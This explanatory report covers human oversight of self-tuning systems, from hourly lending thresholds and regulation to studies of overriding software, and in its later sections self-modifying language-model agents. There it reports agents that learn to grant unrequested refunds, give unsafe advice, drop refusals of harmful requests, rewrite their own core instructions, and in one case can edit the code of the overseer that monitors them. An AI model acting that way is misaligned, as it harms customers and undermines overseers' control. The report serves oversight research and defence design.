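The trading rules are written as if a person made each change, but an hourly tuner makes changes itself. It is also unclear whether a new threshold counts as a change to the software. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing for national supervisors in February (ESMA, 2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a material change includes anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk profile, which would cover many new thresholds. Linklaters reports that firms should also watch for small changes that add up, as the PRA expects of banks.

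In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The lender must name the main factors, such as a missed payment, but it doesn't have to mention that the threshold fell three minutes before the application.

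The regulation's official commentary allows the lender to choose these factors by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. If the threshold moves every hour, the comparison group changes too, and two people with identical records could receive different reasons. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to assess them for 25 months, but it does not expressly require them to keep old versions of a threshold.

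In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision, as datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment. The court was interpreting the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the EU's data protection law. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a firm that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which will balance the interests at stake.

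The words "actually applied" suggest that describing today's rule is not enough if the rule has changed since the decision. The court also thought it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. But the customer who was refused at 14:03 would have got the loan an hour earlier with the same score. The ruling does not settle whether a lender has to tell her this, or how long it must keep old thresholds.

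### Accountability and a test for it

Even if the lender can fully explain the refusal seven months later, the customer has already gone without the loan. Reconstruction provides accountability after the fact, but it contributes to control only if people can act on it in time. If staff work out within ten minutes why the threshold fell, they can restore it to 74 and offer loans to the 36 affected applicants the same day. If it takes them three weeks, the tuner will have run about 500 more times.

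A regulator could test this by choosing 100 past refusals at random, plus a few from just after a threshold change. It should start from messages customers received, because a sample from the lender's log would miss any refusals the log left out. Within one day, staff who did not build the system would have to identify the threshold in force, reproduce the decision and the update, name the person who approved the tuner, and count the people the previous threshold would have treated differently. If the lender could not reconstruct 3% of its refusals, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

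To test control as well, the regulator could plant harmful changes in a test copy and require staff to find the affected applicants and correct the decisions. It could also alter an old log entry to see whether anyone notices. A lender with excellent records might still fail this part if staff check them only after a customer complains.

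## How well people supervise systems that tune themselves

Even a lender with perfect records needs someone to notice a bad threshold and replace it with a better one. Researchers have mostly measured how well people supervise software's individual decisions. Someone who supervises a self-tuning system may have three different tasks, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the others.

| Task | Example at a bank | What the person has to know |
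|---|---|---|
| Override an output | Release one refused payment | Whether this customer is honest |
| Correct a setting | Raise a fraud threshold from 70 to 80 | How many honest and fraudulent payments score between 70 and 80 |
| Revise an objective or limit | Double the cost that the tuner assigns to a wrong refusal | What wrong refusals really cost, and how the tuner will respond |

### Managers who overrule software

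Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged products to remove from particular stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores where the software had flagged it, and the merchants' decision in the rest.

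The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining ones. New products have short sales histories, so the merchants probably knew things about them that were not yet in the data. The retailer could therefore do better by allowing overrides only for growing products. It could discover this only because it had ignored the merchants' overrides in some stores and seen what the software's choices earned.

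*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger trials at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. Zalando's algorithms set a weekly discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion closely, can override the algorithm with a bigger discount, which then applies in every country.

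Zalando's software could forecast how each override would change the profit margin. The first trial covered only the half of overrides with the worst forecasts and blocked them for randomly chosen groups of products. The second trial covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the chosen groups. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that managers had tried to discount.

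| Overrides blocked | Prices | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst half, by forecast (15 days) | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All (13 days) | +14% | −39% | −38% | No significant change |

The 237% figure is probably so large because these products earned little profit to begin with. In the second trial, blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, but that effect was not statistically significant. Both trials were short compared with a fashion season, so they may have missed the later cost of unsold clothes.

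Huelden and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to block bad overrides and keep good ones. This should work on average, but the forecasts may lack the information that led a manager to intervene. If a fashion has just ended and the software still predicts strong sales, a manager's deep discount will look like a mistake when it is most needed. Zalando could check for this by letting through a random share of the overrides it would otherwise block, much as Stripe does with payments it would otherwise refuse.

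A second group of managers at Zalando approves the category managers' discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's business constraints. This review is closer to meta-level oversight than choosing individual prices is, but the trials did not measure whether this review improved results.

### Control or reassurance

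People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school students in a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

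Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 points, and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. The groups that could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of their members used it.

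Being able to move a forecast by 2 points gives people very little control over a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. Even a perfect adjustment would leave an error of 15.5, and people with this option moved the forecasts by only 1.33 points on average. They gained mostly reassurance. This helped them because the model was better than they were, but it might have made them just as willing to accept a bad one. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to believe that the model was superior. A software supplier could win a bank's trust in the same way, by letting the bank's staff move a fraud threshold two points up or down, but the bank would be wrong to count this as control over the tuner.

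Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues chose a method for all 20 forecasts in advance, and in that respect their decision was closer to a configurer's work than an override is. In the first study, about two-thirds of those who could not adjust the model turned down the more accurate method. But they had no experience of the task, whereas a configurer would usually have past results to examine. Reluctance to delegate also isn't universal. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports adoption rates of at least 45% in every version of its experimental pricing game.

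### Complacency and loss of skill

Some evidence from control rooms suggests that people and reliable software together perform better as the software takes over more of the task, and that extra human intervention can make the result worse. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found this benefit for routine work. They also found that people coped worse when the automation failed, especially if it had been choosing actions, as a tuner does, and not just analysing information.

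When bad changes are rare, a reviewer can harm a good system by rejecting far more good changes than bad ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of a tuner's changes is bad, and a reviewer rejects 90% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer will reject about 0.9 bad ones and 50 good ones, so 98% of the rejections are mistakes. The review is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than about 55 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true of a change that refuses thousands of customers, but it is unlikely for a slightly wrong discount on a dress.

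The reviewer may not keep catching 90% of bad changes. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. People noticed about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Supervising a tuner with a steady record while doing other work resembles the constant-reliability condition.

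Expertise offers only limited protection against wrong suggestions from AI. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A short, plausible reason for a new threshold could mislead a configurer in the same way.

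Skill can also fade in people who still do the work. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics whose doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

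In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to fly by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A configurer's work is more like those tasks, because recognising that a threshold is wrong is harder than typing in a new one.

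### When supervisors add value

The merchants and category managers helped most when they had information that the software lacked and time to use it. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied hotels where managers set room prices with advice from an algorithm. The managers struggled with the volume of recommendations, according to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from Wagner's university, PLUS.

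The shortage of time also affected the advice. In Garcia and colleagues' model, software that advises managers who find it costly to change prices does best by recommending a price other than the ideal one, and the managers then set worse prices. Similarly, if a bank rewarded its tuner for getting changes approved, the tuner might learn to propose whatever busy reviewers accept. The reviewers would then see a biased selection of possible changes.

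Supervisors also need feedback, but a number alone may not help them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the fashion chain Zara, where software recommended discounts for clearance sales. A pilot had raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the recommendations. Although their goal was revenue, they kept to an old rule of thumb that focused on how soon the stock would run out.

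Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed its advice. After Zara added a reference point to help them interpret the measure, managers of franchised stores went from following 46.4% of recommendations to following about 56%. Revenue also rose, so the extra trust seems to have been justified, though higher agreement alone would not prove that managers were judging the advice better.

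A configurer who corrects a threshold can get more direct feedback from a champion-challenger test that compares the tuner's value with the corrected one. If the bank ran such tests on many corrections, and let through a sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse, each configurer would learn which kinds of correction help.

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The first three are a way to intervene, enough information, and the freedom to override the system. These overlap with the sceptics' questions about knowing, judging and changing a rule. Staff can lack the freedom to override a system even when the software has an override button. Advisers at Polish job centres could formally change how an algorithm had classified unemployed people, but they had too much work, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

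The fourth condition is that supervisors have intentions that suit the role. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A supervisor's intentions matter even more when the supervisor revises objectives, because a single choice then affects every later decision.

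None of these studies measured how much a working manual fallback helps. The cooling trial that alternated daily between a learned controller and Trane's rules shows that a firm can keep its fallback in regular use. But those rules were automatic, so the trial is weak evidence about a fallback that depends on a team of analysts.

### Settings, objectives and a missing experiment

These results apply directly to people who override single outputs, but less well to people who correct settings. People who correct settings can test a new value on past cases, but their mistakes affect thousands of customers. Google's comparison of hand-set and learned memory limits shows that software can choose better settings than engineers do, but not how well engineers notice and correct a limit the software has set wrongly.

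The evidence described here is only indirect on how well people set a tuner's objectives and limits. The EDPS paper deliberately concentrates on supervision while a system is running, and none of the experiments asked people to revise a tuner's objective. Such revisions are also harder to score. Kesavan and Kushwaha could judge both merchants and software by profit, but if a manager changes a tuner's objective, each version will usually score better on its own objective, so researchers need a separate measure.

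An experiment could supply one by simulating a bank whose true costs, including the harm to honest customers, the researchers had fixed in advance. About 200 people who configure such systems for a living would each supervise a copy of the same tuner for several months. Half of them, chosen at random, would set some thresholds by hand every week. A separate random draw would choose half of the 200 to see evidence from outside the tuner, such as the outcomes of a sample of refused payments.

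The researchers would plant wrong refusals, thresholds shifted by faulty data, objectives that left out an important downside, and limits that had become too loose. If practice raised the share of people who caught a given fault from 40% to 60%, a study with about 100 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could also use the same 200 people to test the effect of outside evidence, because half would receive it and each half would contain equal numbers of people with and without practice.

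The researchers could also count the harm from needless changes by running each simulation again with nobody supervising the tuner and comparing the total costs. Suppose each fault caught saves £20,000 and each needless change costs £5,000. A supervisor who catches six faults but makes 15 needless changes saves £45,000 overall, while one who catches four faults and makes two needless changes saves £70,000.

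If most people caught the wrong refusals and shifted thresholds but missed the flawed objectives, even with practice and outside evidence, sceptics could reasonably say that meta-level oversight exists in name only. If people needed practice to catch these problems, firms that cut their configurers' manual work to save money would also lose some of their control.

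## Language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

The simulated tuner in that experiment could move a bank's thresholds, but only people could change its objective and limits. Some language-model agents can change their own objectives and limits too. A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for example by searching files or issuing refunds. Its rules are mostly text and code, which a language model can write. A self-modifying agent changes its own prompts, memory, tools, workflow or code in ways that shape its later behaviour.

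### How one conversation becomes a rule

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes a loop that such an agent repeats. The agent acts, here by refunding an annoyed customer £30 that the shop didn't owe. It receives feedback, here a five-star rating. It proposes changes, such as a note about this customer or a general rule to offer refunds to anyone who sounds annoyed. It selects one of them, or none, by how useful each seems. It then commits any change it selected by saving it where later conversations will use it.

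The rating shows that the refund pleased one customer, but it doesn't authorise the agent to refund others. Chen and colleagues argue that a system should therefore check permission separately from usefulness before it turns a single success into a general rule.

| What the agent changes | Example in the shop | When the change has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Check the order date first" | In every conversation |
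| Memory | A record of the £30 refund and its rating | When the software retrieves the record |
| Tool | A small program that issues refunds | When the agent runs it |
| Workflow | Write three draft replies and send the best | In every job that uses the workflow |
| Code | The software that runs the agent | Potentially everywhere, including the update loop |
| Model weights | The numbers inside the neural network | In every answer |

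The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed, so most of these agents learn by changing the other five. People can read all five, which is an advantage over a fraud model that stores what it has learned across millions of numbers.

### GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuner whose settings are English sentences. In one test, a system answers questions that require two searches, and GEPA improves the prompt used to write the second search query.

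1. GEPA divides the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set, and scores the starting prompt on the comparison set.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few examples from the feedback set.
3. It shows a language model the prompt, a record of what happened, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. The model works out which instructions helped or hurt and writes a new prompt.
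4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few examples and discards it unless the average score improves.
5. If the score does improve, GEPA scores the new prompt on the whole comparison set and adds it to the pool.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

The starting prompt was one line asking for a query. The final prompt ran to dozens of lines and included lessons from earlier mistakes. One lesson was that if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the second should name the region.

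In step 2, GEPA sometimes picks a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt A solves the first three of four comparison examples, B solves only the fourth, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example. It then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. GEPA keeps B despite its poor average because B contains something that A lacks.

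Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and it used up to 35 times fewer runs. People supplied the scoring measure, the examples and the budget, and GEPA could change only the prompts. People therefore have the same kind of control over GEPA as over an ordinary tuner, but its output is unusually easy to read.

### Agents that edit their own code

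Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave an agent much more to change. In each round, the best version so far read the results of all earlier versions, chose an improvement and edited the agent's own code. The researchers then tested the new version on programming problems. They scored each attempt as

0.5 × (result) + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds),

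and halved the score if the agent ran out of time. An agent that solved a problem in 150 seconds for $2 would earn 0.825. But one that gave up immediately at no cost would earn 0.5, as much as one that solved the problem and used almost all of the money and time. As with the weights in Google's Autopilot, people made the important judgement when they chose these numbers.

Over 15 rounds, the agent raised the share of problems it solved from 17% to 53% on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test based on faults in real software. The rounds cost about $7,000 in total. The agent wrote itself better tools, such as one that changes part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Its score rose unevenly, from 47% in round 9 down to 27% in round 13 and up to 53% in round 14. With only 50 problems, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 7 percentage points, so the highest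 score among 16 versions probably overstates how good that version is. On mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model already did well alone, the agent found little to improve.

A second language model, the overseer, checked the agent's activity every 30 seconds by default and could cancel its work. However, the agent could edit the overseer's code. Robeyns and colleagues also gave people a live display of everything the agent did. They considered this a strong safeguard while the model's weights stayed fixed, but clearly inadequate by itself for a system that also retrains its model.

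The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system tests its rewrites instead. It keeps an archive of agents and picks one to develop further, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version may contain an idea that leads to better agents later.

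After 80 rounds, the share of problems the best agent solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. The system did worse without the archive, or with an editing agent that never improved. The agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose which agents to develop.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind these 2025 percentages, has since lost credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The gains may still be real, since each agent faced the same faulty tests before and after its changes, but the percentages are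 a poor measure of how much ordinary programming work the agents could do.

Some systems have fewer restrictions than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that they achieved gains across several fields.

### An agent that people already use

OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that spread rapidly, shows that self-modification has moved beyond research projects. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can run commands and change files. Its core instructions are in a text file called SOUL, which the agent can rewrite. It also stores what it learns in its current context, new notes, logs, program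 code and files that describe its skills. An owner who wants to know what the agent has learned may have to check all of these as well as SOUL.

### Learning from success

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether ordinary learning could make agents less safe. They let a coding agent work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save summaries of the strategies it had used. Before these rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

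The researchers also gave models records of past actions and the ratings that followed, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often chose whatever had scored well before, even when it was wrong for the current user. A customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent whose records showed good ratings for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Averaged across the models, 71.8% of the answers were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no records.

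In most of these tests the researchers wrote the records themselves, so the results show how models use such records but not how often they would arise. One test instead simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had learned from this to link refunds with good ratings.

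Tools and workflows also caused problems. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where age and postcode can also identify a patient. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents handled the second task in each pair unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

In another test, a program improved an agent's workflow for writing code, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A reviewer who read the new workflow would have seen nothing about safety in it. The agent wrote three answers and selected one, but the selection step tended to favour the most detailed answer, and a refusal has little detail. If each answer were independently a refusal 36.3% of the time, all three would be refusals 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although three answers to the same request are not independent.

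### Harmless experience

Agents can become less safe without being given bad examples. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, then tested them on harmful tasks. All seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks than before.

A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so as a control, the researchers replaced the experience with extra general instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that three of the models carried out.

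| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Records of completed tasks show how to proceed but contain no examples of when to stop. A record of lighting a stove helps an agent cook, but it also makes the agent more likely to light something when it shouldn't. Giving the agents more records at a time made them less safe, and their safety did not recover as they kept learning.

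Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. A bank faces the same trade-off when it lowers a fraud threshold, but these agents have no numeric threshold for anyone to adjust.

### Newer models and a contrary result

Liu and colleagues repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. In customer service, no model gave unsafe answers in more than 10% of cases without records, but ten of the 11 did so in at least 90% of cases with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, it carried out harmful tasks more often after gaining experience, so passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the other.

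This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same researchers worked on both studies and each percentage rests on only a few cases. Even without any records, some models gave unsafe answers in up to 80% of the sales cases, so memory doesn't explain all of the failures there.

By contrast, the same report found that OpenClaw agents failed fewer safety tests after spending 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where some of them rewrote their own SOUL files. Liu and colleagues used 30 tests to see whether deceptive web pages could lead the agents into harmful actions. Across four models, failures fell from 35 to 24 out of 120, and no model got worse.

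Two of the four models improved by a single test. All four used the same rewritten file, which came from one agent, so the result shows that this file helped, not that each agent's own changes would have. The forum was also unusual in that 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Reading so much advice to be careful may have made the agents more cautious, and a forum that praised speed might have had the opposite effect. The starting instructions mattered too, since agents that began with the most cautious SOUL files tended to leave them unchanged. Still, the experiment is good evidence that self-modification does not always make an agent less safe.

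Liu and colleagues found no defence that worked reliably for every model and situation. Warning models not to rely too heavily on their records cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models got worse in sales after the warning.

### Stopping an action and removing its cause

If the shop's manager notices an undeserved refund and blocks it, the rule that led to the refund is still in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that can look the same in a report of a blocked action: the system stopped one event, it repaired the stored item that caused the event, or it also repaired everything derived from that item.

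In the shop, the refund record may have led to a summary that links refunds to high ratings. The agent may then have written a tool that offers refunds automatically and shared it with the agent that handles complaints. Deleting the original record changes neither the summary nor the tool. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, 80% of unwanted influences that had passed into a skill remained after their source was deleted.

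A stored rule can also stay inactive for a long time. The survey describes a test of 21 agent set-ups. All of them wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 caused harm in a new session. A test that looked only for harm would have passed the other six, even though their unsafe skills might have become active later.

The shop could restore a copy of the agent from before the bad rating, but it would lose everything useful the agent had learned since. If the agent saves 40 lessons a day and staff discover the problem after ten days, restoring the copy removes 400 lessons to get rid of one. To remove only the bad lesson and the entries derived from it, staff would need a record of which earlier entries each one came from. Even then, a summary of 50 conversations may not show how much any one contributed. Chen and colleagues found little research testing whether such repairs reached every derived entry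 or lasted once the agent resumed learning.

Instructions to ignore bad lessons are easier to add but only partly effective. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost. A similar reminder in the workflow that selected among three answers raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%, still far below the original 36.3%.

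### Who can write to the rules

Engineers could usually assume that the tuners in earlier sections would not change the objective, limits or tests that people had set. With a self-modifying agent, they have to check which of these the agent can edit.

| System | What it can rewrite | What it cannot rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | The scoring measure, the examples, the budget and the test for new prompts |
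| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agents' code, including their prompts and tools | The archive, the choice of which agent to develop, and the model's weights |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own code, including the overseer | The model's weights |
| OpenClaw | Notes, skills, code and its core instructions | The model's weights, and any files its owner locks |

People who think humans keep control by setting the objective need a scoring measure that the agent can't edit, but that isn't enough. The shop's agent can't rewrite a customer's rating, but it can raise the rating by giving money away, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Suppose a £30 refund raises the chance of a five-star rating from 60% to 90%, and each five-star rating is worth £5 to the shop. The refund brings in £1.50 on average and costs £30, yet an agent that counts only ratings will keep offering it.

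Chen and colleagues describe a design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the scoring procedure can change along with the agent. A rise in score from 70 to 80 could then mean that the agent improved or that the test became easier. To tell the difference, people would need to score both versions of the agent on an old copy of the test that the agent could not change.

A limit is more reliable when the payment system enforces it than when it is only written in the agent's prompt. The shop could write in the prompt that refunds above £50 need approval, but the agent might rewrite the prompt, and a model doesn't always follow its prompt anyway. If the payment system rejects larger refunds, the limit is part of the constraint envelope. The shop would also need a cap on the daily total, since 300 unrequested refunds of £30 would cost £9,000 without breaking the £50 limit.

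Developers can also limit what an agent may do on the basis of stored information. In one experiment in the survey, software labelled each memory with the authority of its source, so that the agent could not later treat a customer's claim as an instruction from the shop. Across 350 pairs of cases, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% of cases to none, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. Such labels help prevent unauthorised actions, so they would not have helped the medical agent, which was allowed to offer reassurance but did so at the wrong time.

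A change gate can detect such failures if it tests the behaviour that has changed. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests that each version must pass before it edits the next one. The coding agent whose refusal rate fell to 54.4% could have passed a gate that measured only programming skill. Testing it on 50 harmful requests would have been enough to reveal the drop, because the old version would have refused nearly all of them and the new one about 27.

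The gate must also test the agent with its whole memory. In Zhao and colleagues' study every record was harmless, so a reviewer who approved records one at a time would have had no reason to reject any. A single bad lesson can also change the agent's behaviour before anyone runs a test. If the shop's agent has 1,000 conversations a day, it completes 60 in under an hour and a half. The shop could let the agent collect lessons during the day but use them only after they pass a test overnight. This would slow the agent's learning. The tests and the program that applies them would also have to run where the agent has no write access. A bank would have to design such a gate itself, since SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI.

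Readable rules are not always easy to judge, as the innocuous workflow showed, and an agent may rewrite a SOUL file a week after its owner corrects it. But this rewriting is easier to prevent than the slow loss of skilled staff, because an owner can make the file read-only in a few seconds. It is harder to know whether owners will accept that restriction if agents with more freedom perform better. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent give them some reason to refuse it, although the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without being able to change its own archive or selection rules.

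A firm could test its control by planting a harmless but unwanted lesson in a copy of the agent, such as ending every message with a particular phrase. After several hundred conversations, when the lesson has had time to spread into summaries and tools, staff who don't know where it started would try to remove it. The copy would then resume learning, and the firm would check whether the phrase came back.
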